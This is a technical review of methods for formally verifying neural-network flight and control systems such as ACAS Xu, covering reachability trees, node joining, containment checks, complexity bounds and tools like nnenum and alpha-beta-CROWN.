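*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a trade-off for controllers with continuous commands. Tools that pass a set of states from one step to the next lose too much precision, while tools that encode the plant and network together as one optimisation problem cannot handle large networks. The paper's algorithm, CLIPPER, represents all the control steps as a single computational graph, so it can bound a late state as a function of the initial state without enclosing the set in a new box at each step. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a neuron or state variable and analyses the cases separately.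 The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but the tree branches on these splits instead of on commands. The paper still calls scalability "the central obstacle" in the field.

### Long horizons and high control frequencies

The horizon is in the exponent of the node count, so doubling it roughly squares the number of leaves. With two children per node, a tree over 40 steps has $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ nodes, about a million times as many as a tree over 20. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* reports a test on CartPole, a task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. For horizons beyond 10 steps, verification did not succeed within 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) for any of the controllers.

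A horizon of $\tau$ seconds contains $q = \tau/T$ control steps of $T$ seconds each, so a controller that runs more often needs a deeper tree for the same period. Suppose a box stays close to a boundary between two commands for one second. At one control step per second, the analysis follows two possible commands, but at ten steps per second it may have to follow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of commands, many of which lead to almost the same states.

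A high control frequency also gives errors more opportunities to accumulate. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak measured this effect in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), using a simulated aircraft that follows a taxiway from camera images. They divided its two state variables, sideways position and heading error, into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells. The analysis proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from 90 per cent of the cells when the controller ran at 1 Hz, 89 per cent at 2 Hz, 76 per cent at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz.

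The method used a fixed grid instead of a growing tree, so the fall cannot come from an exponential number of nodes. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute it to the error added at every step. At 100 Hz the aircraft moves 5 cm per step, but the cells are at least 15 cm wide, and the analysis counts a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft can reach only a small part of it. A higher control frequency usually improves performance, so a designer may have to choose between the controller that flies better and the one that is easier to verify. Because of this conflict, the team developed a continuous-time abstraction, described below.

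### Smaller cells or fewer cells

Smaller initial cells produce smaller trees, because a small box meets fewer decision boundaries and gives tighter network bounds. But halving a cell along each of its $n$ dimensions replaces one tree with $2^n$ trees. The split saves time only if the new trees are, on average, less than $1/2^n$ the size of the old one.

In three dimensions, each split replaces one tree with eight. Over 20 control steps, a split that lowers the branching factor from 2 to 1.5 reduces the total from 2.1 million nodes to about 80,000, or 10,000 per tree. A split that lowers the branching factor from 1.2 to 1.1 increases the total from 225 nodes to 512. Further splitting can still be worthwhile in the second case, despite the extra computation, because smaller boxes may turn a failed proof into a successful one.

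Splitting cells never removes the decision boundaries. A grid with $k$ intervals in each of $n$ dimensions has $k^n$ cells, and a smooth boundary passes through roughly $k^{n-1}$ of them. Doubling $k$ therefore halves the share of cells on the boundary but multiplies the number of boundary cells by $2^{n-1}$.

The number of cells grows fastest with the dimension of the state. At 128 intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 16,384 cells, three give 2.1 million and five give 34 billion. Clavière and colleagues had to divide only the intruder's starting position on the circle and its heading. They used 629 arcs of 80 ft and 316 heading intervals of 0.01 radians, which gives the 198,764 cells. The run took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores. Dividing both speeds into ten intervals each would have produced a hundred times as many cells, and at the same rate the run would have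 taken more than three years.

### The difficulty of analysing one network exactly

Determining exactly which commands the network can issue from each box could remove spurious branches. If the network's inputs form a box, this means checking, for each command, whether some input in the box gives that command a score no higher than any other command's. The box and the score condition are sets of linear constraints on the network's input and output, respectively.

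The paper that introduced Reluplex claimed that this problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) found gaps in the proof and repaired them. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

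The original proof used the network's input as the certificate, but an input made of real numbers may need too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead record whether each ReLU is active (passes its sum on) or inactive (outputs zero). Once these states are fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, and a linear program can find a suitable input or show that none exists. The problem is hard because there are so many combinations of states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations, although many may be impossible.

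To prove that the problem is hard, Sälzer and Lange translate logical formulas into networks. They need inputs that behave like the truth values 0 and 1, although a network accepts any real number. A small subnetwork supplies them by computing

$$z = \max\left(0, \tfrac12 - x\right) + \max\left(0, x - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero only if $x$ is 0 or 1. Other subnetworks stand for "not", "or" and "and", so a suitable input exists exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. They then show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer.

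Removing a branch instead requires a proof that no input in the box leads to the command. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether this kind of property holds is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for "no" answers, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. One output is enough to compare two commands because it can represent the difference between their scores.

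Controller networks can be hard to verify even though they often have only a few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies how verification time depends on the number of inputs $d$ and layers $\ell$. A ReLU network with at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer divides its input space into at most about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions, and its output is linear on each. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture, is true, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound on the number of regions is roughly $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$.

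These are worst cases, and a small box is usually much easier to analyze. Most ReLUs are either active throughout it or inactive throughout it, which leaves few combinations to check. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Smaller boxes can therefore reduce the time spent on each node as well as the branching factor.

### Undecidability and the bounded horizon

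The undecidability result mentioned above concerns the whole loop over an unlimited number of steps. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* proves it by using a plant whose new state is simply the network's output and making the loop work as a computer.

The computer is a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers of any size. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter that isn't zero, or jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops.

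Three state variables hold the current line number and the two counters. For each line, the network contains a subnetwork that recognises whether this line is the current one. Three ReLUs are enough for such a test, since

$$\max(0, p-\ell+1) - 2\max(0, p-\ell) + \max(0, p-\ell-1)$$

equals 1 if the line number $p$ is $\ell$ and 0 if it is any other whole number. The subnetwork for the current line carries out its instruction, while the others copy the three values unchanged. The output layer subtracts the surplus copies, and the plant stores the result. One control step thus executes one instruction, and the loop reaches the line marked "stop" exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether the machine stops, which is impossible. The construction needs only six hidden layers.

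In this proof the network's output contains the counters, so the set of commands is infinite. The problem remains with a finite set of commands, because each instruction changes the three numbers by one of finitely many amounts. The controller could select the change as its command, and a plant could add it to the state.

The theorem does not make any particular controller impossible to verify, and it does not apply to a fixed number of steps. A user can run a two-counter machine for 20 instructions and see whether it has stopped. For a set of starting states, the answer is still computable if the set has flat faces and the plant is linear, because a ReLU network and a linear plant turn such a set into finitely many sets of the same kind. An algorithm that checks 0 steps, then 1, then 2, and so on will eventually find an unsafe state if the loop can reach one, but will run forever if the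 loop is safe.

Reachability can be hard to compute even over a bounded horizon. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, study continuous piecewise affine maps, which apply a linear function plus a constant on each of finitely many regions. ReLU networks can compute such maps. Deciding whether a map leads from one region to another within a given number of steps is NP-complete in two or more dimensions, when running time is measured against the number of steps itself.

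The proof encodes the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of $n$ given whole numbers add up to a target. The digits of one coordinate of the starting point record which numbers to include. At each step the map reads one digit and adds the corresponding number to a running total in the other coordinate. The starting region contains all $2^n$ selections, much as a reachability tree with two commands may contain $2^n$ paths after $n$ steps. Unless P = NP, any sound analysis that always finishes in polynomial time will fail to prove that some safe systems of this kind are safe.

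## Joining nodes and discarding repeated ones

Joining nodes and checking for containment both keep a reachability tree from growing exponentially. Joining replaces several nodes with one larger node, so the analysis can fix in advance how many nodes it will expand at each depth. However, the larger node may include unreachable states that make the proof fail. A containment check discards a node whose states and command already lie inside an explored node. This adds no unreachable states, but it helps only if the system keeps returning to states like those it has already visited.

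### Joining under a node limit

Clavière and colleagues set a limit $\Gamma$ on the number of nodes at each depth. If a depth has more than $\Gamma$ nodes, the algorithm reduces their number before expanding any of them:

1. It groups the nodes by command.
2. Within each group, it computes the distance between the centres of every two boxes.
3. It picks the two closest boxes in any group.
4. It replaces their nodes with one node that has the same command and the smallest box containing both.
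5. It repeats these steps until at most $\Gamma$ nodes remain.

To find the smallest box that contains two others, the algorithm takes the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds for each variable. If one box has $x$ between −45 and −1 ft and the other has $x$ between −60 and −20 ft, the joined box has $x$ between −60 and −1 ft. The joined box contains both original boxes, so the soundness proof for the tree still applies.

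A joined node can have several parents, so the structure is no longer strictly a tree. A path through such a node may combine the beginning of one trajectory's command sequence with the end of another's. Such a path may therefore reach the unsafe set without corresponding to any command sequence the controller can issue.

The algorithm never joins nodes with different commands, because the command determines both how the plant moves next and which network runs. $\Gamma$ therefore cannot be smaller than $P$, the number of commands. ACAS Xu has five advisories, so any six nodes include at least two with the same advisory, and the algorithm can always reduce them to five. It cannot always reach four, because the five remaining nodes may all have different advisories.

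With the limit in place, the analysis expands at most $\Gamma$ nodes from each initial cell at each control step. The total time is then at most about

$$C \approx N_0 \cdot q\,\Gamma \cdot (c_{\text{plant}} + c_{\text{net}}).$$

The maximum number of expansions now grows linearly with the number of steps $q$ instead of exponentially. With a limit of five, doubling the horizon from 20 steps to 40 raises the maximum for one cell only from 96 expansions to 196.

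Joining itself takes little time. Each of the $\Gamma$ expanded nodes has at most one child for each command, so each group contains at most $\Gamma$ nodes. With five commands and $\Gamma = 5$, the algorithm compares at most 50 pairs of boxes before each join.

Clavière and colleagues claim linear running time only if each plant simulation and each network analysis takes a bounded time. Passing intervals once through the network meets this condition. An exact verifier may not meet it in practice, because a larger joined box leaves more ReLUs undecided and may take far longer to analyse.

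### What a join adds to the reachable set

The one-dimensional example shows how much precision a join can lose. The plant moves one unit left or right at each step, and the controller steers it back towards zero with a delay of one step. There are two commands, so the smallest possible limit is two. The tree first exceeds this limit at depth 3, with three nodes. Two of them, [−1.2, −0.8] and [0.8, 1.2], share the command +1, and the algorithm joins them into [−1.2, 1.2]. The new box is 2.4 units wide, but the original boxes cover only 0.8 units, a third of it.

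The added states include positions around zero, where the analysis must allow for both commands. The table below continues the example with a limit of two.

| Depth | Nodes after joining | Range of positions without joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | [−1.2, 1.2] with +1; [0.8, 1.2] with −1 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| 4 | [−0.2, 2.2] with +1 and with −1 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| 5 | [−1.2, 3.2] with +1 and with −1 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
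| 6 | [−2.2, 4.2] with +1 and with −1 | −2.2 to 2.2 |

From depth 4 onwards, every joined box contains positions on both sides of zero. The analysis therefore allows both commands everywhere, and the range grows by one unit in each direction at every step. If all positions 2.5 units or more from zero are unsafe, the full tree proves the loop safe over any number of steps, but with a limit of two the proof fails during the fifth step.

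A limit of four loses no precision in this example. The tree contains several identical nodes from depth 5 onwards. The algorithm joins these first because the distance between identical boxes is zero, which leaves at most four nodes at any depth. The right limit therefore depends on how many separate groups of states the system has, which is hard to know before running the analysis.

Joining boxes tends to waste more space in higher dimensions. Two equal squares that touch at one corner fill half of the smallest box around them, while two equal cubes that touch at one corner fill only a quarter. The distance between centres is a crude guide to the waste. If a horizontal box of 100 by 10 ft and a vertical one of 10 by 100 ft cross in the middle, the distance between their centres is zero, but their joined box measures 100 by 100 ft, and 81 per cent of it lies outside both original boxes.

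The distance formula has another weakness for ACAS Xu, because it adds squared differences in feet to squared differences in radians without weighting them. A heading difference of one radian (57 degrees) counts the same as one foot of separation, so the rule picks pairs almost entirely by position. But one extra second of strong turn changes the intruder's relative heading by 3 degrees, which moves a 600 ft/s intruder about 31 ft sideways in every later second. Scaling the variables first, or estimating how much volume each join would add, might avoid some poor joins.

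### The ACAS Xu experiment

Clavière and colleagues tested the algorithm on the ACAS Xu encounter described above, with both speeds fixed. They ran the analysis for up to 20 control steps from each of the 198,764 initial cells. They set the node limit to five, the smallest value that five commands allow. When a proof failed, the algorithm split the cell into eight by halving it in $x$, $y$ and heading, for at most two rounds.

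The whole analysis took about 12 days and proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states. This figure, the coverage, gives partial credit for cells that the algorithm had to split:

$$c = \frac{100}{198{,}764}\left(n_0 + \frac{n_1}{8} + \frac{n_2}{64}\right),$$

where $n_0$ is the number of original cells proved safe, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of parts proved safe after one and two rounds of splitting. Suppose that five of a cell's eight parts pass, and that half of the 24 smaller parts of the other three pass as well. The cell then counts as $\tfrac58 + \tfrac{12}{64}$, or 81 per cent covered.

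The unproved 9.7 per cent equals about 19,300 whole cells. Coverage was lowest, at around 75 per cent, where the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and between 85 and 100 per cent elsewhere. These diagonal approaches were also the slowest to analyse. At 50,000 seconds for each 500 ft, a fifth of the circle would take nearly all of the 12 days.

Clavière and colleagues suggest that diagonal approaches, rather than head-on ones, are the most critical for the controller. The results are roughly the same on the left and right, as expected for a symmetrical problem. But low coverage doesn't necessarily mean the controller performs badly. A region with many decision boundaries produces more branches, and so more joins and looser boxes, so a proof can fail there even if the aircraft never come close.

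The paper leaves the search for actual collisions in the unproved cells to future work. Bak and Tran later found collisions with these networks, but the one described above involved much more unequal speeds and does not show whether collisions occur in these cells.

The map of proved and unproved cells is useful even without a complete proof. Clavière and colleagues propose a monitor that would switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved cell. They also suggest generating extra training data from regions with low coverage.

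The experiment had no run without joining, so it does not measure how much joining saved. It also used only one limit, five nodes at each depth, so it does not show how coverage would change with a limit of ten or twenty. Splitting makes the effect of joining harder to estimate. Trees from smaller cells branch less and need fewer joins, but a join that makes a proof fail can cause the algorithm to split the cell and build many more trees. The limit of five may therefore have increased the total time for some cells.

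### Star sets instead of boxes

A different set shape can reduce the over-approximation that makes trees grow. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, used star sets for a closed-loop analysis of the same five ACAS Xu networks. A star set has a centre $c$, some basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a list of linear constraints on their coefficients:

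$$\{\,c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; A\alpha \le d\,\}.$$

A program rotates a star set by rotating its centre and basis vectors, leaving the constraints unchanged. The result is exact, so rotation does not enlarge a star set as it does a box. The program cuts a star set along a plane by adding one constraint. The nnenum verifier uses such cuts to divide a set into parts that each receive a single advisory. This preserves the link between state and command, which boxes lose.

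The paper's algorithm has no joining step, but it records which set belongs with which advisory. In the paper's example, the network may issue two advisories from every set. If a tool keeps separate lists of sets and advisories, it has to try every combination, and the number of sets soon grows fivefold at each step, reaching 781,250 at step 10. If it stores each set with its own advisory, the number only doubles at each step, reaching 512. Defining a node as a pair therefore slows the growth, but the growth is still exponential.

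Manzanas Lopez and colleagues defined ten encounters in which the ownship may start anywhere in an area 10,000 ft wide and 400 ft long. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, each proved all ten safe. The average time was 172 seconds with nnenum and about 39 hours with NNV. According to the paper, nnenum took less time mainly because it uses a faster method for the plant's motion and splits sets only when necessary, whereas NNV divides the starting set in advance.

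The paper contrasts these complete proofs with the 75 per cent coverage that Clavière and colleagues obtained for intruders approaching from the side, but the two analyses covered different encounters. In the ten test cases, the intruder is at least 43,736 ft from the centre of the ownship's starting area, compared with 8,000 ft in the earlier experiment, and each aircraft has a single heading in each case. The controller also runs every two seconds instead of every second.

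The guarantees differ too. In this work, nnenum approximated the plant's motion with a linear model built around numerical simulations, whereas Clavière and colleagues used validated simulation with a guaranteed error bound. Star sets probably helped, but the comparison cannot show how much.

### Containment checks

A system that keeps returning to the same states produces the same nodes repeatedly. In the one-dimensional example, the full tree has 749 nodes after 20 steps and 92,731 after 40, but only eight of them are distinct.

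| Node | Box and command | Children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.2, 0.2] with −1 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | [−1.2, −0.8] with +1 | 4 |
| 3 | [−1.2, −0.8] with −1 | 5 |
| 4 | [−0.2, 0.2] with +1 | 6, 7 |
| 5 | [−2.2, −1.8] with +1 | 2 |
| 6 | [0.8, 1.2] with +1 | 8 |
| 7 | [0.8, 1.2] with −1 | 1 |
| 8 | [1.8, 2.2] with −1 | 7 |

An analysis with a containment check expands each of these nodes once. When it reaches node 2, 1 or 7 again, it discards the copy. This turns the infinite tree into a finite graph with cycles, and the analysis ends after eight expansions.

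This graph proves safety for all time. A trajectory that starts in node 1 is in one of that node's children after one step, and every child listed in the table is also one of its eight nodes. By induction, the trajectory never leaves the eight nodes. No position in them, or on the way between them, is more than 2.2 units from zero, so the loop never reaches the unsafe positions, which begin at 2.5.

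A node can be discarded as a repeat only if both its box and its command match those of an earlier node. Nodes 2 and 3 have identical boxes, but their commands move them in opposite directions during the next step. If the controller had other memory that influenced its decisions, such as a counter, the check would have to compare that too.

The system must also be time-invariant, meaning that its behaviour depends on its current state but not on the time. The ACAS Xu equations satisfy this condition, but the general model of Clavière and colleagues does not guarantee it, because its plant equation $f(t, s, u)$ can depend on $t$. If the wind changed on a schedule, for example, the same state and command could lead an aircraft to different places depending on the time. Making time a state variable would restore time-invariance, but time never repeats, so no later node would lie inside an earlier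 one.

With a finite horizon, an analysis can discard a repeated node only if the copy it has already explored had at least as many steps left. Suppose the horizon is 20 steps and an analysis has followed one branch to its end, exploring a node at depth 15 and the five steps after it. If it then reaches the same node at depth 3, with 17 steps left, it cannot discard the node because it has not checked the last 12 steps. An analysis that expands the tree level by level avoids this problem because it always explores the shallower copy first.

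A node can also be covered by several explored nodes together without lying inside any one of them. For example, the boxes [0, 1] and [1, 2] together cover [0, 2]. If all three carry the same command, the analysis can discard [0, 2], because every trajectory in it is already in one of the smaller boxes. Checking for coverage by a union finds more redundant nodes than comparing pairs does, but it takes more computation.

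*VESPA* (2026), which verifies decision-tree controllers, divides each box along the tree's boundaries so that every piece has one action. At each verification step, it then drops exact duplicates and any piece that lies inside another with the same action.

In practice, sets rarely repeat as neatly as in the one-dimensional example. Validated simulation always adds a small margin for error, so a box that should return to [−0.2, 0.2] may come back as [−0.2001, 0.2001] and fail the check. The check works best if the controller draws nearby trajectories together enough to outweigh this margin. In a single ACAS Xu encounter, the aircraft approach each other and then separate, so later boxes seldom lie inside earlier ones. A check between trees could find some overlap, because encounters from neighbouring cells pass through similar positions. Clavière and colleagues treated the cells as independent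 problems that could be solved in parallel, so no tree could use the results of another.

### Measured effects of merging

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) verifies an autonomous system with statistical bounds on its perception errors. Its appendix compares three ways of treating redundant branches over 90 steps, a kind of comparison that the ACAS Xu experiment lacks. The first keeps every branch. The second, which the paper calls opportunistic, merges a redundant branch into an existing one when this adds no over-approximation. The third, the greedy version, also encloses branches in simpler, larger sets so that it can remove more of their children.

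The table gives the range of results over the six settings for which the paper reports all three versions.

| Method | Average time | Change in time against no merging | Change in largest reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 2,508 to 11,605 s | – | – |
| Opportunistic | 2,084 to 5,249 s | 17 to 55 per cent less | none |
| Greedy | 1,471 to 3,096 s | 28 to 73 per cent less | 33 to 46 per cent larger |

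Opportunistic merging saved time without losing precision, as a containment check does. Greedy merging saved more time but enlarged the sets, as joining does. Both saved the most time in the setting where the analysis without merging took longest. The percentages come from one system and one tool, so we cannot use them to estimate how much joining saved for ACAS Xu. They do suggest that an analysis should remove redundant nodes before joining distinct ones.

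### Proofs without a time limit

The containment check can turn a finite computation into a proof for unlimited time, as it did in the one-dimensional example. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) applied this idea to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. They describe their method as the first to verify such systems for unlimited time.

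Their analysis computes a sequence $X_0, X_1, X_2, \dots$, where $X_t$ contains every state that the system can be in after $t$ steps. It stops successfully at the first step $k$ for which

$$X_k \subseteq X_0 \cup X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1},$$

provided that none of these sets contains an unsafe state. From then on, the system can only reach states that the analysis has already covered. If some $X_t$ touches the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive. The analysis may also run forever, because nothing guarantees that the sets will ever repeat.

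The model has no delay between computing and applying a command. The command depends only on the current state, possibly with bounded noise, so the containment check can compare sets of states without comparing commands. Time is discrete, and the safety check covers only the states at each time step.

Each $X_t$ is a union of template polyhedra, flat-sided shapes whose faces point in directions that the user chooses in advance. A box, for example, has faces that point along the axes. An octagon adds diagonal faces, which limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables. For each polyhedron, command and direction, the program finds how far the next state can lie in that direction.

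To do so, it solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 0 if the ReLU is active and 1 if it is not. One constraint admits only states from which the network selects the command being considered. The program therefore moves each part of a set with the command the network selects there, whereas the box-based expansion applies every possible command to the whole box.

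The choice of directions decided whether the proofs succeeded. In one test, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s, and every tenth of a second the controller selects either acceleration or braking at 1 m/s². Boxes were too coarse for this test because they bound each car's position separately. If the lead car is anywhere between 100 and 120 m along the road and the other car is always 15 m behind it, the box allows the second car to be anywhere between 85 and 105 m, so it includes states in which the cars have already collided.

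Octagons bound the distance between the cars and so avoid these false collisions, but they also bound how far the cars have travelled. The distance travelled keeps growing, so no later set lies inside an earlier one. Bacci and colleagues designed a template that bounds the distance between the cars, their relative speed, the lead car's speed and the follower's acceleration, but not the cars' position along the road. With this template, later sets began to fall inside earlier ones, and the analysis could stop.

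Bacci and colleagues made a similar choice for CartPole, which needed a template that covers the pole's angle and angular velocity but ignores the cart's position. The standard task limits how far the cart may move. They removed this limit, so their proofs show only that the pole stays upright. In the third test, where a controller keeps a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards, both boxes and octagons were sufficient.

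The next table shows how many trained controllers the analysis proved safe within 300 seconds. The averages cover successful proofs only.

| Test | Shape | Proved safe | Average steps to closure | Average number of polyhedra | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Car following, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
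| Car following, noisy sensors | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| CartPole, 0.001 s steps | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| CartPole, 0.02 s steps | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

With two possible commands at each step, a full tree could have more than $10^{140}$ leaves after 467 steps. The successful proofs for exact sensors needed an average of 610 polyhedra, or about 1.3 per step, after the program removed redundant ones. These proofs covered 47 seconds of driving before the sets closed, and the guarantee then extends to all later times.

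Sensor noise reduced the number of proofs from 20 to five. This does not establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of the controllers remain safe with noise, because a controller also counts as unproved if the analysis runs out of time or its sets are too loose. None of the failed proofs comes with an actual collision.

The CartPole tree closed after fewer steps when the steps were shorter, and one more controller passed verification. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the opposite for the taxiing aircraft, because their method rounds sets up to whole grid cells at every step. Template polyhedra don't have to fit a grid, which may explain the difference, but six controllers are too few to be sure.

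*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses template polyhedra, but its method for refining the sets requires the template to bound every state variable. It therefore cannot leave a variable such as road position unbounded. In both approaches, the quality of the result depends on the template, and Bacci and colleagues had to design theirs by hand for each type of system.

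### Checking only the critical states

In many states, the controller's next command doesn't affect safety. For example, if an intruder is far away, the aircraft can still avoid it after any single command. A verifier can skip these states and check the network only where a wrong command would make a collision unavoidable. Genin, Papusha and colleagues developed this approach in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (2021).

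A state is "safeable" if the aircraft can still avoid the intruder at the next time step whatever the controller does now. A state is critical if the aircraft can do so only if the controller takes a suitable action now. In the remaining states, no action now can guarantee safety, or a collision is already unavoidable. These definitions assume the intruder behaves in the worst possible way.

Every action from a safeable state leads to a safeable or critical state, and so does a suitable action from a critical state. If the network chooses a suitable action in every critical state, an encounter that begins in a safeable or critical state can therefore never end in a collision. The proof needs no tree because it covers only one decision at a time. Like the eight nodes in the one-dimensional example, the safeable and critical states form a set that the system never leaves, but the verifier computes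 this set from the motion of the aircraft before it analyzes the network.

The one-dimensional example is simple enough to check this way by hand, again with positions 2.5 units or more from zero counted as unsafe. If the current command is −1 and $x$ is above −1.5 but not above −0.5, the plant will end the step between −2.5 and −1.5. Another −1 would then take it to −2.5 or beyond, so the controller must select +1, which it does because $x$ is negative. The mirror-image case, with command +1 and $x$ from 0.5 up to 1.5, works the same way. In every other state from which safety is still possible, the controller can select either command.

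Checking these two ranges proves safety for all time. It also covers far more starting states than the tree did, namely every position and command for which the first step stays within 2.5 units of zero.

Genin and colleagues tried the method on a simplified vertical encounter. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration within fixed limits at every time step. The intruder tries to hit the ownship, which can accelerate slightly faster (0.2 units compared with 0.15). The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and outputs an acceleration instead of picking from a list of commands, so the method does not require a finite command set.

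The state space, which covers relative altitude, relative vertical speed and the time until the aircraft come into horizontal conflict, was divided into 23.2 million small cubes. Only about 185,000 of these, or 0.8 per cent, were critical. The solver Z3 checked each critical cube and proved for 21,400 of them, or 12 per cent, that the network always chooses a suitable acceleration. In over 90 per cent of the others, it found a state where the network's choice violated the safety condition.

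The network therefore failed in most of the situations the test was designed to check. Not every violation would necessarily lead to a collision, because the safety condition is conservative. It assumes a hostile intruder and replaces the exact boundary of the critical region with a step-shaped approximation. Only 9.9 per cent of randomly sampled scenarios ever entered a critical cube. Genin argues in *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* that evaluating the critical set can guarantee safety for a large part of the state space. The 9.9 per cent figure does not provide such a guarantee, because it comes from sampling and depends on how the scenarios were chosen.

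The method moves much of the difficulty from the network to the plant. Before checking any decision, the verifier needs the set of states from which safe flight is still possible against any intruder. Genin and colleagues could compute the boundaries of this set easily because the functions that describe them are monotonic (they only rise or only fall as a variable increases). The same calculation would be considerably harder for ACAS Xu, which has turning aircraft, five networks and a one-step delay.

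## Splitting state sets and tightening network bounds

Joining and containment checks deal with nodes that the analysis has already created. Tighter bounds on the network prevent some nodes from being created by ruling out commands that the controller never issues from a given box. Splitting the box has the same effect and can also separate the states that lead to one command from those that lead to another.

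### Comparing two scores directly

The controller in the one-dimensional example selects +1 if $x$ is negative and −1 otherwise. A small network can make the same choice with two scores, $A$ for the command −1 and $B$ for the command +1:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) - x.$$

The higher score wins and ties go to −1. Since $A - B = x$, the command −1 wins exactly when $x \ge 0$.

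Suppose the analysis reaches the box [0.1, 0.5]. Every position in it is positive, so the controller can only select −1. Interval arithmetic puts $A$ in [2.1, 2.5]. For $B$, it subtracts a number between 0.1 and 0.5 from a number between 2.1 and 2.5, which gives [1.6, 2.4]. The intervals overlap, so the analysis adds a spurious branch for +1. But $B$ could reach 2.4 only if $x$ were 0.5 inside the ReLU and 0.1 outside it, which is impossible because $x$ has the same value in both places.

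As in the earlier two-neuron example, a verifier with linear bounds can avoid this by bounding the difference between the scores. It then works backwards to the input, keeping a coefficient for each intermediate value, as Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN. In this example, the ReLU's output gets a coefficient of 1 from $A$ and −1 from $-B$. These cancel and leave $x$, which is at least 0.1 in the box, so $A$ always exceeds $B$ there and the spurious branch disappears.

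Splitting the box would also remove the branch, but would take more computation. On a box $[a, b]$ of positive positions, interval arithmetic rules out +1 only if $b < 2a$. Halving [0.1, 0.5] repeatedly until every piece meets this condition gives [0.1, 0.15], [0.15, 0.2], [0.2, 0.3] and [0.3, 0.5]. This takes seven analyses of the network, compared with one for bounding the difference.

If a neuron's sum can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the upper of the two lines that enclose its ReLU can be too high by up to $-lu/(u-l)$, which is 0.25 for a range of [−0.5, 0.5]. Splitting a state set into smaller boxes tightens the network bounds because it narrows this range, which reduces the error. The error is zero once the sum can no longer change sign.

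With more than two commands, the verifier may be able to rule out a command even if no single rival beats it everywhere. Suppose that $x$ lies in [−1, 1], the highest score wins, and the scores are $-x$ for turning left, −0.1 for flying straight and $x$ for turning right. The controller never flies straight, because one of the turns always scores at least zero. But turning right scores lower than flying straight at $x = -1$, and turning left scores lower at $x = 1$. If the verifier splits the interval at zero, turning left beats flying straight by at least 0.1 throughout the negative half, and turning right does so throughout the positive half. Alpha-beta-CROWN can handle such "at least one of these" conditions by computing all the score differences together and accepting a piece as soon as one of them is positive throughout it.

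### Branch-and-bound inside a network verifier

Alpha-beta-CROWN usually checks a condition in three stages. It first uses gradient descent to search for a counterexample, which here is a state from which the network issues the command being checked. If it finds one, the box contains a state with that command, and tighter bounds cannot remove the branch. Otherwise it computes bounds once for the whole box. If these bounds are inconclusive, it uses branch-and-bound, which splits the box, discards the pieces that already satisfy the condition, and splits the rest again. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out, the tree must keep the command, because leaving it out would make the proof unsound.

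The simplest rule cuts the longest side of the box in half. For an ACAS Xu box 500 ft long and 0.04 radians wide in heading, this rule would always cut the distance unless the program rescaled the variables first. An alternative multiplies each side's length by the variable's coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. In an invented example where the bound changes by 0.0001 per foot and by 5 per radian, the products are 0.05 and 0.2, so the verifier cuts the heading. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule but note that it does not always improve the result.

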